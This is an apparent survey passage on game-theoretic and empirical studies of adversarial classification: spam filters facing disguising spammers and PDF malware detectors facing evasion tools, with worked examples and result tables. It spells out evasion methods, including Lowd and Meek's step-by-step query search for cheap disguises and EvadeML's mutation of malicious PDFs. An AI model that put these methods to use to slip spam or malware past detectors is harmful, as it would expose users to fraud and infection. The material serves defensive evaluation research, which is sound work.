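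Brückner and Scheffer avoid this by letting the sender move messages anywhere in feature space and requiring the sender's loss to be smooth and convex (never curving downwards). The best response then always has the form x + τw, with one unknown number τ per message and one equation to determine it. Standard software can solve the resulting problem, although it may find weights that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The model is also less realistic, since some points in feature space may not correspond to any email that a person could write.

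With squared losses, the best overall solution is within reach. In this version the sender wants the filter to give some target score z, and minimises (w·x′ − z)² + γ‖x′ − x‖², where γ plays the role of ρ. The score after the best response is

(w·x + αz)/(1 + α), with α = ‖w‖²/γ

This is a weighted average of the original score and the target. If ‖w‖² = 5 and γ = 5, then α = 1, and a sender with a target of −1 can lower a score of 2 to 0.5, halfway to the target.

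Bishop and colleagues used this structure in 2020 to find the global solution, but their method had to solve about 30 large optimisation problems in a row. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, reduced these to a single, simpler problem and reported speeds up to 20,000 times higher. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, solved a simulated case with 30,000 features and 15,000 examples in 0.68 seconds, compared with 342 seconds for the 2021 method. Almost all the entries in that dataset were zero, and on data without zeros the new method was only about twice as fast.

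These methods cover only linear predictors with squared losses. A squared loss also models a spammer's goals poorly, because it penalises a score below the target as much as one above it, even though a spammer has no reason to avoid a lower score, which makes the message look more legitimate.

### When it is rational to play a Nash equilibrium

Brückner and colleagues argue that a Nash equilibrium is a sensible choice only if four conditions hold:

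1. Both players act simultaneously.
2. Both know both cost functions and both action sets.
3. Both act rationally, in the sense of minimising their own costs.
4. The game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

The fourth matters because the players can't coordinate. If there are two equilibria and the owner prepares for one while the sender plays the other, both may do arbitrarily badly.

An equilibrium exists whenever the losses are smooth and convex, the penalties curve upwards in every direction, and the action sets are bounded and convex. Unlike the two-trick game, this one needs no randomisation. Uniqueness takes more. The two losses must have the same curvature, and the cost of changing one message must not depend on what happens to the others, unless both players weight the messages identically. The penalties must also be strong enough. With logistic losses, it is sufficient that

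λρ ≥ n·Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ

If all messages count equally, this simplifies to λ ≥ 1/ρ. The smaller the sender's penalty for changing messages, the more the owner has to hold down the filter's weights. For ρ = 8, λ must be at least 0.125.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Brückner and colleagues tested it by running two algorithms from random starting points on samples of 400 emails. The runs always reached the same equilibrium when the condition held, and also when λ was up to four times too small. When λ was 8 or 16 times too small, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

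Brückner and Scheffer's 2009 proof of uniqueness had used different conditions, and Kanzow, a mathematician at the University of Würzburg, found a flaw in it. The proof split a matrix into a sum of two matrices, showed that the eigenvalues of each had positive real parts, and concluded that the same was true of the sum, which does not follow. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (4, 1) both have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has rows (2, 4) and (4, 2) and eigenvalues of 6 and −2. The 2012 proof relies instead on positive definiteness, a stricter property that does carry over to sums. The 2011 paper still cites the old conditions, so the 2012 conditions are the ones to use when checking a game for uniqueness.

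In practice, the first condition is often the doubtful one, and the Potsdam papers differ on it. In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer warned that an owner may be unwise to play a Nash strategy if spammers can probe the filter with test messages. The 2012 paper calls the Stackelberg assumption of full information "usually a pessimistic approximation of reality", because email providers and credit card companies don't publish their defences in full. Both points are fair, and the choice between the models depends on how much an attacker can learn before attacking, which an evaluator can investigate for a particular system.

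In some other models, the attacker commits first. Brückner and Scheffer object that the attacker would then reveal how the data will change before the owner picks a filter, which leaves the owner with an ordinary training problem.

### When the order of moves makes no difference

In some games, an owner who isn't sure what the attacker can see doesn't need to choose between the Nash and Stackelberg models. Korzhyk and colleagues study security games, in which a defender spreads limited resources over a set of targets and an attacker picks one. Covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The usual examples are airport checkpoints and air marshals on flights, but the two-trick game also fits, with the tricks as targets.

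In these games, Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimise the attacker's maximum gain. They also prove that the equilibria are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter if the two sides prepare for different ones. A Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy if any resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group.

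Their counterexample shows what bundling can do. In terms of detectors, imagine a scanner that can either check for tricks 1 and 2 together or check for two other tricks that no attacker would want to use. The payoffs are:

| | Attacker, caught | Attacker, missed | Defender, caught | Defender, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Trick 2 | 3 | 4 | −2 | −3 |

The defender would much rather face trick 1. If the scanner runs the useful check with probability c, the attacker expects 5 − 3c from trick 1 and 4 − c from trick 2, which are equal at c = 0.5. A defender who publicly commits to c = 0.5 can keep the attacker on trick 1 and get 9.5. If the attacker can't see this probability, the defender has no reason to hold back the useful check and always runs it. The attacker then uses trick 2, and the defender gets −2.

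The equivalence also fails in many games where the attacker can attack several targets at once. Spammers and fraudsters usually do this, so it is risky to assume that a detector built for one order of moves is also right for the other.

### A follower who only wants to be accepted

Hardt and colleagues keep the owner as leader. Their follower, like the 2004 spammer, makes a change only if it reverses the decision and costs less than the gain. The follower receives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so the gain here is 2.

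With weights (2, −1) and ρ = 5, the linear-loss sender accepted a penalty of 0.5 to lower a score from 2 to 1, although the filter still blocked the message. Lowering the score to 0 would have carried a penalty of 2, so a strategic follower would leave the message unchanged.

The follower also has no interest in making the classifier wrong. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a good student admitted to a good college, where both the student and the college gain. The leader's payoff is the accuracy of its decisions, measured against what people were like before they changed anything.

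Their introductory example is a school that uses the number of books in a child's home to predict success. The school wants to admit children from homes with at least 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.05. A family will buy at most 39 books, since 40 would cost 2, which is all that admission is worth. The school can therefore set the bar at 139. Families with 100 books buy 39 more and get in, while families with 99 would need 40 and don't buy them. The decisions are perfectly accurate, but families with 100 to 138 books have to buy more even though they already qualified, and the school's payoff doesn't count that expense. If these families don't know about the bar, the school turns them away. A test of such a classifier needs to include legitimate inputs that nobody has adjusted.

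Here too, the cost function determines whether the problem is tractable. Hardt and colleagues give efficient, near-optimal algorithms for separable costs, where the cost of a change is the value of the new state minus the value of the old one, or zero if the difference is negative. The books are an example. For general distance measures, finding even an approximately optimal classifier is NP-hard. The squared distance in the Potsdam games is not separable, so these algorithms don't apply to them. On review spam from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard SVM even when there was little gaming and the cost function was deliberately inaccurate.

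### Tests on four email collections

Brückner and colleagues tested their Nash filters on about 480,000 messages from an email provider, mailing lists, their own inboxes and TREC 2007, a public spam collection. In the first test, the owner trained a filter on 400 old messages, and the sender altered a different 400 according to the Nash equilibrium. The table compares logistic regression, a standard classifier based on a weighted sum of features, with its Nash version. The scores are F-measures averaged over 100 repetitions. An F-measure combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked messages that are spam, and a perfect score is 1.

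| Collection | Logistic regression, unaltered mail | Logistic regression, altered mail | Nash version, unaltered mail | Nash version, altered mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Private inboxes | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.979 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, the Nash filter does equally well whether or not the sender alters anything. But it loses 0.033 on unaltered mail to gain 0.013 on altered mail, so its average score is higher only if senders alter their mail this way more than about 72% of the time. On the mailing lists, it loses 0.003 to gain 0.018, and the break-even point is about 14%.

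Logistic regression scored 0.912 against a sender who was responding to the Nash filter. A sender adapting to the logistic regression filter itself would choose different changes, and the experiment doesn't measure how much damage those would do. Brückner and colleagues call the setting "semi-artificial" because they can't be certain that real spammers play a Nash equilibrium.

The second kind of test used real mail with no simulated attacker. The researchers trained filters on old messages and tested them on later ones, divided into 20 consecutive periods for each collection. This gives 80 comparisons for each pair of filters, and they counted a win when the difference was statistically significant. The 2011 paper has the widest range of models:

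| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Nash v. logistic regression | 72 | 0 |
| Logistic Stackelberg v. logistic regression | 57 | 5 |
| Logistic Stackelberg v. Nash | 16 | 14 |
| Linear Stackelberg v. Nash | 17 | 33 |
| Logistic Stackelberg v. linear Stackelberg | 23 | 10 |
| Worst-case model v. Nash | 2 | 57 |

Allowing for an adversary helped greatly, but the order of moves hardly mattered. The logistic Stackelberg and Nash filters were statistically indistinguishable in 50 of the 80 comparisons and split the rest almost evenly. Assumptions about the sender's payoff mattered more, since the linear and worst-case versions did worse. In the 2012 tests, a minimax SVM that allowed for spammers deleting up to 25 words per message even lost to an ordinary SVM, by 30 wins to 20.

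These results show that the game-theoretic filters perform better on future mail. The results are weaker evidence that spammers behave as the games assume, because mail also changes over the years for reasons unrelated to any filter. The filters had little advantage on TREC 2007, which covers only about three months. Their advantage also shrank with more training data, and training the Nash filters took up to 150 times as long as training the standard ones.

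### The number nobody could estimate

Every equilibrium score above depends on ρ, the attacker's cost parameter. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it by training on the 2,000 oldest messages in each collection and tuning on the next 2,000, hoping that senders had already begun to adapt. They could set the owner's parameter λ this way, but ρ had almost no effect on performance on the tuning data, even though it clearly affected performance on later mail. They chose ρ = 8 for the logistic version because it generally worked best across many values of λ.

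The choice has large consequences for the attacker that the model describes. In Brückner and Scheffer's logistic Stackelberg model, the sender makes these changes to an average message:

| ρ | Words added or deleted per spam message | Words added or deleted per legitimate message |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.2 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| 64 | 15.8 | 0.0 |
| 256 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| 1,024 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

An owner who can't estimate ρ can't tell from old mail whether to prepare for a spammer who rewrites 2 words or 32.

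The one-feature example shows how much a wrong guess about ρ can reduce the owner's payoff. Suppose the owner solves the game correctly but assumes ρ = 1, when changes are really half as expensive (ρ = 0.5). With the Stackelberg filter, the owner then earns 0.50 instead of the predicted 1.50. With the Nash filter, the owner earns −1.13 instead of 1.13, which is worse than having no filter.

An equilibrium score is therefore a prediction about one assumed attacker, and readers need to know which value of ρ was used and where it came from. Putting a probability distribution on ρ avoids relying on a single value, though someone still has to choose the distribution. A simpler check is to fix the filter's weights, lower ρ step by step, compute the attacker's best response to those weights at each step, and report the value of ρ at which the filter is no longer worth using.

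## Stating what each side knows about the other

An owner who can't estimate ρ doesn't know how much the spammer loses by disguising a message, and the spammer rarely knows the filter's weights. Most of the games so far rule out both gaps by assuming common knowledge, which means that each player knows both players' payoffs and options, and knows that the other does too. Rios Insua and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic in security, where each side tries to hide such information. Dalvi and colleagues also doubted it, although they used it.

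Rios Insua and colleagues also sort attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the detector, which is rare except among insiders. A black-box attacker can only send inputs to the detector and watch the results. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, which Rios Insua and colleagues consider the most common case in security.

### Finding a cheap disguise by trial and error

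Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how well a spammer can do against a filter with secret weights by sending it test messages. The spammer can submit any message and learn whether the filter blocks it (a membership query). The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and knows which features the filter may use and how much each change to a message reduces its value to the spammer.

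The spammer wants a cheap disguise and doesn't need a full copy of the filter. Let a(x) be the cost of turning the ideal spam message into x. The minimal adversarial cost is

MAC = min a(x), over every message x that the filter delivers

A disguise is near-minimal if the filter delivers it and its adversarial cost is at most k times the MAC, for some fixed k. Lowd and Meek count a type of filter as vulnerable if a spammer can always find such a disguise with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

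Some filters are not vulnerable in this sense. Suppose a filter delivers exactly two messages and the spammer starts with the one they prefer less. Finding the other takes luck or a search through exponentially many messages.

Linear filters, such as naive Bayes, are much easier to attack. If features can take any value and costs are proportional to the size of each change, the search goes as follows:

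1. Start from the blocked message and change its features one at a time to match the delivered one. When the filter's decision flips, the feature just changed must have a nonzero weight.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message is almost exactly on the filter's boundary, then move it one unit into the delivered side.
3. From there, change each of the other features on its own until the decision flips. The smaller the change required, the larger the weight.
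4. Go back to the ideal spam message and change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost.

Changing one feature is enough because no other feature lowers the score more for the same money. By making more queries, the spammer can bring the cost of the disguise as close to the minimum as they like.

Words that are either present or absent don't allow this kind of fine adjustment. Lowd and Meek prove that finding out whether a given word can affect the filter's decision is NP-complete. But if every change to the ideal spam counts equally, a spammer can still find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The spammer starts from the delivered message and lists how it differs from the ideal spam. The spammer then undoes any difference, or replaces any two with a single new one, whenever the message still gets through.

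Suppose the spammer needs to lower the score by 10, and these words are available (the spammer doesn't know the numbers):

| Word added | grammar | dialect | vowel | clause | noun | suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in score | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The delivered message contains the last four words, which give a reduction of 11. The spammer can drop "suffix" but none of the others. Replacing "clause" and "noun" with "grammar" gives a reduction of only 9, and no other swap does better. The search therefore ends with three words, although "grammar" and "dialect" would have been enough.

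The spammer's search can't end with a disguise that uses more than twice the minimum number of changes. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most effective change would lower the score by more than some pair of the current changes combined, and the spammer would already have replaced that pair with the single change.

### How many test messages it took

Lowd and Meek tried an optimised version of this search on two linear filters, naive Bayes and a maximum entropy model, trained on the 500,000 Hotmail messages from their *Good Word Attacks* study. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the spammer mostly worked from a much shorter list of English words. Each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail. The table gives results from 1,000 runs for each filter and word list:

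| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
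| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

No disguise required more than 1.5 times the minimum number of word changes. At one query per second, 261,000 queries would take three days and 9,000 would take two and a half hours. Using a shorter word list cut the median number of queries by about 90% and added between 2 and 11 words to the median disguise, so a spammer can disguise spam effectively while knowing only a small fraction of the features.

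These figures exclude the runs in which the spammer never found a word that flipped the decision, which made up 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against the maximum entropy model. Lowd and Meek thought a spammer could probably succeed in these cases by editing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages, but they didn't test it.

The search also assumes that the filter always gives the same answer to the same message. Lowd and Meek left open the questions of noisy and frequently retrained filters. An owner who retrains the filter every day would change it before a three-day search finished, though the weights might not change enough to affect the search.

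### Bayesian games

A filter's owner can't learn a spammer's payoffs by querying the spammer. Game theorists usually model this uncertainty as a Bayesian game, a framework that dates from John Harsanyi's work in 1967. Each player has a private type that determines the player's payoffs, and the other player knows only how likely each type is. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, no type of either player can gain by changing strategy alone.

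In the 2004 example, before any disguises, x accounts for 4,000 spam messages and 5 legitimate ones, and x′ for 50 spam messages and 10 legitimate ones. The owner blocks a message if the odds of spam exceed 5.5 to 1, and turning x into x′ costs the spammer 1.3. Suppose 60% of the copies of x come from high-value spammers, who earn 20 per delivery, and 40% from low-value spammers, who earn 2. If the filter always blocks x, high-value spammers gain from the disguise when x′ has more than a 6.5% chance of delivery (1.3/20), and low-value spammers gain when it has more than a 65% chance (1.3/2).

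At equilibrium, the filter blocks x every time and delivers x′ 6.5% of the time. This makes high-value spammers indifferent between disguising a message and sending it as x. They disguise 5 of their 2,400 copies, while low-value spammers disguise none. The 5 disguised copies bring x′ to 55 spam messages and 10 legitimate ones, and at that ratio of 5.5 to 1 the owner is indifferent between blocking x′ and delivering it.

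The spammers would need to know the mail counts, the owner's penalty for losing legitimate mail and the payoffs of other spammers to work out that they should stop at five. In a Bayesian game, neither side needs to know the opponent's type, but both must agree on the probabilities of the types. Rios Insua and colleagues consider this common prior unrealistic in security as well.

Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, applied the idea to models that predict a number instead of a class, and found conditions for a unique equilibrium under squared losses. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, extended these conditions to other smooth, convex losses, including the logistic loss, which suits spam filtering better.

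*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) studies a classification game in which the attacker's gain from each attack is the defender's loss, but the defender doesn't know the attacker's type. The paper proves that the defender's equilibrium strategy also maximises the defender's worst-case average payoff, so it offers some protection if attackers behave differently than the equilibrium predicts. In the basic model, both players know everything except the type, including how common attacks are and what legitimate data look like. The paper also gives a training method that lets the defender do without some of this knowledge.

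### Simulating the attacker's decision

Adversarial risk analysis gives up on equilibrium and advises only one of the players. The owner treats the spammer's decision as an uncertain event and forecasts it. Naveiro and colleagues apply this to classification in four steps:

1. The owner chooses probability distributions for the spammer's gains and costs, and for the spammer's beliefs about which messages the filter will block.
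2. The owner draws one value from each distribution, works out what a spammer with those values would do, and repeats this many times.
3. The share of simulated spammers who turn x into x′ becomes the estimated probability of that change, P(x → x′).
4. The filter compares expected payoffs using

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x → x′)·P(x | spam), summed over every possible original x

In the 2004 filter, every P(x → x′) was 0 or 1, because its owner claimed to know exactly what the spammer would do.

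To continue the example, the owner still thinks that 60% of the copies of x come from high-value spammers. The owner assumes that spammers expect the filter to block x, but has no idea how likely they think x′ is to get through, and so treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Four of the draws might look like this:

| Value of a delivery | Spammer's belief that x′ gets through | Expected gain from disguise | Decision |
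|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 8.0 − 1.3 = 6.7 | Disguise |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.0 − 1.3 = −0.3 | Leave unaltered |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.6 − 1.3 = 0.3 | Disguise |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.0 − 1.3 = −0.3 | Leave unaltered |

Over many draws, high-value spammers use the disguise 93.5% of the time and low-value spammers 35% of the time. Overall, spammers disguise 0.6 × 93.5% + 0.4 × 35% = 70.1% of the copies. The owner therefore expects this mail:

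| Message | Spam | Legitimate | Odds of spam | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1,196 | 5 | 239 to 1 | Block |
| x′ | 2,854 | 10 | 285 to 1 | Block |

If this forecast is right, a filter that ignores disguises would deliver x′ and miss 2,854 spam messages. One built on the assumption that every spammer uses the disguise would deliver x and miss 1,196. The new filter catches all of this spam but also blocks all 15 legitimate messages.

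The spammer's beliefs are the hardest part to model because they depend on what the spammer thinks the owner will do, which depends on what the spammer thinks the owner expects, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping at the level where the owner has no further information and using a flat distribution there, as in the example. In their own tests, they used a shortcut and centred the spammer's beliefs on an estimate of the probability the owner would assign to each message being spam.

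### Results on spam

Naveiro and colleagues tested their filter against the same one-word attack that Rios Insua and colleagues used on naive Bayes in their example. The emails came from Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 messages, 1,813 of them spam. The researchers used 54 words as features, trained on 75% of the messages and tested on the rest.

| Filter and mail | Accuracy | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam missed |
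|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, unaltered mail | 88.6% | about 7% | 19% |
| Naive Bayes, altered mail | 76.1% | about 7% | 50% |
| Adversarial risk analysis, altered mail | 91.9% | 1.9% | 17.7% |

(The published figure for legitimate mail blocked by naive Bayes is 68%, but this looks like a misprint, since the accuracy implies about 7%.)

They then let the spammer add two words and tested the filter on two more collections. To save computing time, this version of the filter sampled from the possible original messages instead of checking them all.

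| Collection | Naive Bayes accuracy | Naive Bayes, spam missed | Risk analysis accuracy | Risk analysis, spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 72.4% | 60.1% | 90.4% | 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam | 53.4% | 100% | 82.4% | 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam | 80.0% | 100% | 95.8% | 5.7% |

The improvement is large, but the conditions favoured the new filter. In the Spambase test with one added word, the simulated spammer's true payoffs were the averages of the distributions the owner had assumed, and those distributions were narrow. For example, each added word reduced the spammer's payoff by 0.5, and the owner assumed a reduction between 0.4 and 0.6. Both filters were also tested on the same altered emails, so nobody searched for weaknesses in the new one. As with the 2004 filter, spammers who stopped using disguises might get more emails through than the simulated spammer did.

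### How much depends on the chosen distributions

One objection is that the owner has replaced unknown payoffs with made-up probabilities. A malware experiment shows how much the choice of probabilities can matter. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, extended the method to other kinds of classifier and tested it on software described by 76 yes-or-no features. When an attacker could change one feature, an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 68% to 52%. A defence that treated every possible original version of the software as equally likely also scored 52%, while one that simulated the attacker's decision scored 66%. Allowing for uncertainty did not help without a good model of the attacker, and here too the researchers had centred the model on the attacker's true values.

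The usual reply is sensitivity analysis, which means varying the assumptions and checking whether the decisions change. In the example with x and x′, the distributions matter only through the share of copies that spammers disguise. The table shows which shares would lead the filter to block each message, for the three penalties from the 2004 experiments:

| Penalty for blocking a legitimate message | Block x if the share is | Block x′ if the share is |
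|---|---|---|
| 10 | below 99.3% | above 0.1% |
| 100 | below 93.7% | above 11.4% |
| 1,000 | below 37.4% | never |

If all spammers were low-value, the share would be 35%, and if all were high-value, it would be 93.5%. With a penalty of 10 or 100, the filter should block both messages whatever the mix, so the owner doesn't need to know the mix. With a penalty of 1,000, the filter should block x only if less than about 4% of the copies come from high-value spammers, so the owner has a reason to find out more about them. The filter's best choice also depends on what spammers believe. If every spammer were confident that x′ would get through, they would all use the disguise, and the filter should deliver x whatever the penalty.

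Assuming too much uncertainty also does harm. In Naveiro and colleagues' simulations, widening the distributions made the filter less accurate when the spammers behaved almost exactly as the owner assumed.

More recent work spreads the uncertainty over whole methods of attack. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, trained models to recognise handwritten digits and tested them with a 50-step attack:

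| Training data | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 96% | 6% |
| Half clean, half altered by a one-step attack | 87% | 14% |
| The same, with random noise added to the attack | 96% | 67% |
| A mixture of several attacks | 97% | 70% |

The mixture included attacks of the same kind as the test, but the noisy one-step attack did almost as well without them. The second row shows a weak form of adversarial training, though, since the usual version trains on multi-step attacks.

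Sensitivity analysis covers only the possibilities someone thinks to vary. In the example, spammers can only change x into x′, so the table has no row for a spammer who disguises x in another way.

### What an evaluator should write down

A robustness score is hard to interpret without four facts about what the attacker knew. The last column fills them in for Lowd and Meek's search:

| Item | What to record | Spam filter search, 2005 |
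|---|---|---|
| Access | Which parts of the detector, its features and its training data the attacker could see or copy | No weights; a list of 1,000 or 23,000 words that the filter used; one blocked and one delivered message |
| Feedback | What the attacker learned from each attempt, how soon and how reliably | Blocked or delivered, with no errors |
| Number of queries | The limit, the number used, and how many searches failed | Medians of 9,000 to 261,000; 16.3% and 27.6% of searches failed |
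| Knowledge of the defence | Whether the attacker knew which defence was in place and could adapt to it | The spammer searched against the filter under test, which never changed |

An evaluation should state the attacker's feedback and number of queries together, because the feedback affects how many queries an attack needs. If a linear filter returns its score as well as its decision, a spammer can measure a word's weight by adding the word to a message and seeing how much the score changes. For a list of 1,000 words, that takes 1,001 queries, compared with medians of 9,000 to 25,000 when the filter returns only its decision.

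The attacker's knowledge of the defence needs its own entry because an attacker can have full access to the wrong detector. The 2004 spammer, for example, knew every weight of a filter that the owner had already replaced.

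## Defining what the attacker can change: lessons from malware detection

An attacker who knows every weight of a malware detector still has to deliver a file that works. Most detectors reduce a file to a feature vector, a list of numbers recording, for instance, whether the file contains a script, and then classify the list. In a feature-space attack, a researcher changes the numbers and assumes that some working file would produce them. A realizable attack changes the file itself, and succeeds only if the detector misses the new file and the file still does its harm. Brückner and Scheffer's senders were feature-space attackers, because they could move a message anywhere in feature space.

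Feature-space attacks are popular because they are fast. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) timed feature-space and realizable attacks on malware. A standard feature-space attack took 0.002 seconds per example, and a realizable one took 45.3 seconds, about 22,650 times as long.

### How a feature-space score goes wrong

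Suppose two PDF detectors each add up the weights below for the features a file has and flag the file if the total is above zero.

| Feature | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Script | 3 | 2 |
| Instruction to run something on opening | 0 | 2 |
| Embedded font | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Image | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Link | −0.5 | −1.5 |

A malicious file has the first two features, which it needs to work, and none of the others. An evaluator tests both detectors with a feature-space attacker who may change any one feature. A real attacker has to keep the script and the instruction, but can copy in a page from an ordinary document, which adds a font, an image and a link together.

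| Test | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered file | 3, caught | 4, caught |
| Any one feature changed | 0, missed | 2, caught |
| One page copied into the real file | 1.5, caught | −0.5, missed |

The feature-space test gets both detectors wrong. It fails detector 1 because of a file that would be harmless, since it has no script, and it passes detector 2 because it never makes three changes at once. A bigger budget doesn't help, because with two changes the attacker can delete both the script and the instruction, and the test then counts both detectors as missing the file.

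Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, put this in general terms. Let x be the features of the original file z, φ the program that extracts features, T the change to the file, and δ the change in features that the attacker wants. Then

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

The extra term η stands for side-effect features, which change only because the file has to remain valid. An attacker who copies the page to get the image also gets the font and the link. Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone designing a realizable attack to state which changes the attacker can make, what behaviour the file must keep, how normal it must look to a person, and which automatic clean-up steps, such as removing unused code, the changes must survive.

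They also prove that a realizable attack exists only if a feature-space attack exists under the limits that real files impose. An exhaustive feature-space search that finds no attack can therefore rule out real attacks, provided that its limits allow every change to the features that modifying a real file can cause. The one-feature limit in the example is too narrow to meet this condition.

In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) deliberately made the attacker's action set too large. A PDF is a tree of objects such as pages, fonts and scripts. One of their guarantees covers every possible insertion under any one of the tree's 42 main branches, including insertions that no working file could contain. The branch for pages alone allows 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations of features, so they calculated a bound on the worst case instead of searching. They proved that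 the detector would catch 92.27% of malicious test files, averaged over three such guarantees. It wrongly flagged 0.56% of harmless files, while earlier detectors without such guarantees flagged under 0.1%. Attackers could still evade the detector with changes the guarantees didn't cover, but an attack adapted to the new detector needed about 3.7 times as many edits as against ordinary detectors.

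### Four PDF detectors and one real attack

Most defences come without a proof. Their developers train them on a feature-space attack and hope that the protection carries over to real files. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested whether it does on four PDF malware detectors, all support vector machines. SL2013 records which of 6,087 common paths through the object tree a file contains. Hidost merges similar paths, which leaves 961 features. PDFRate-R uses 135 numbers describing the file's content and metadata, such as its size and how often certain keywords appear. PDFRate-B records only whether each of these numbers is zero.

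The real attack was EvadeML, an existing tool that randomly inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF. It runs each variant in a sandbox, an isolated machine for observing what a file does, to check that it is still harmful. It then keeps the variants that the detector scores as least malicious and alters them again, for up to 20 generations of 48 variants.

Tong and colleagues hardened the detectors by iterative retraining:

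1. Train the detector on ordinary data.
2. Attack it, starting from malicious files in the training data.
3. Add the altered examples to the training data, labelled as malicious, and retrain.
4. Repeat until the attack produces nothing new or a set number of rounds is over.

*Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) introduces the method and proves that when the process converges, it minimises an upper bound on the detector's loss under attack. The bound holds only for the attack used in step 2.

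One version of each detector trained against EvadeML itself, starting from 40 malicious files. Another trained against a feature-space attacker who picks the feature vector x′ that minimises

f(x′) + λ·Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²

where f is the detector's score and the second term is the transformation cost. When features are either 0 or 1, each change costs exactly λ. At λ = 0.005, the value used in most of the tests, 200 changes cost the attacker as much as one point of the detector's score, so changes are nearly free. They also include impossible ones, such as deleting the script.

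Tong and colleagues then ran a fresh EvadeML attack on each finished detector, using 100 other malicious files. The table gives the share of these files for which the attack failed. The last column is for a refinement explained below.

| Detector | Original | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained in feature space | Feature space, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
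| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate-R | 2% | 96% | 100% | not defined |
| PDFRate-B | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

For the two detectors that look at structure, feature-space retraining helped a great deal but left about a third of the attacks working, whereas retraining on the real attack stopped nearly all of them. For PDFRate-R, feature-space retraining did at least as well as retraining on the real attack, though with 100 test files the four-point gap could be chance. PDFRate-B resisted EvadeML without any retraining, which surprised the researchers because it differs from PDFRate-R only in ignoring how large each feature value is. These results would have been hard to predict without running the real attack.

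After feature-space retraining, Hidost also caught noticeably fewer ordinary malicious files when its threshold was set to flag under 1% of harmless ones, as a malware scanner's must be. Retraining on EvadeML caused no such loss.

The 16% in the first row corrects the 0% that the study introducing EvadeML reported for SL2013. Tong and colleagues traced the difference to a feature extraction bug in EvadeML, which caused it to score the wrong feature vectors and made the detector look weaker than it was. The public version now includes a fix. Such bugs can raise or lower a score, and an evaluator can catch them by saving every file that supposedly evaded detection and running it through the complete detector again.

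### Features the attacker has to keep

Tong and colleagues refined the feature-space test by stopping the attacker from making some of the impossible changes. They call a feature conserved if changing it alone would break the malicious behaviour. In the example with two detectors, the script and the instruction to run it are conserved. If the evaluator fixes those two features and lets the attacker change the other three freely, the feature-space test gives the right answer for both detectors.

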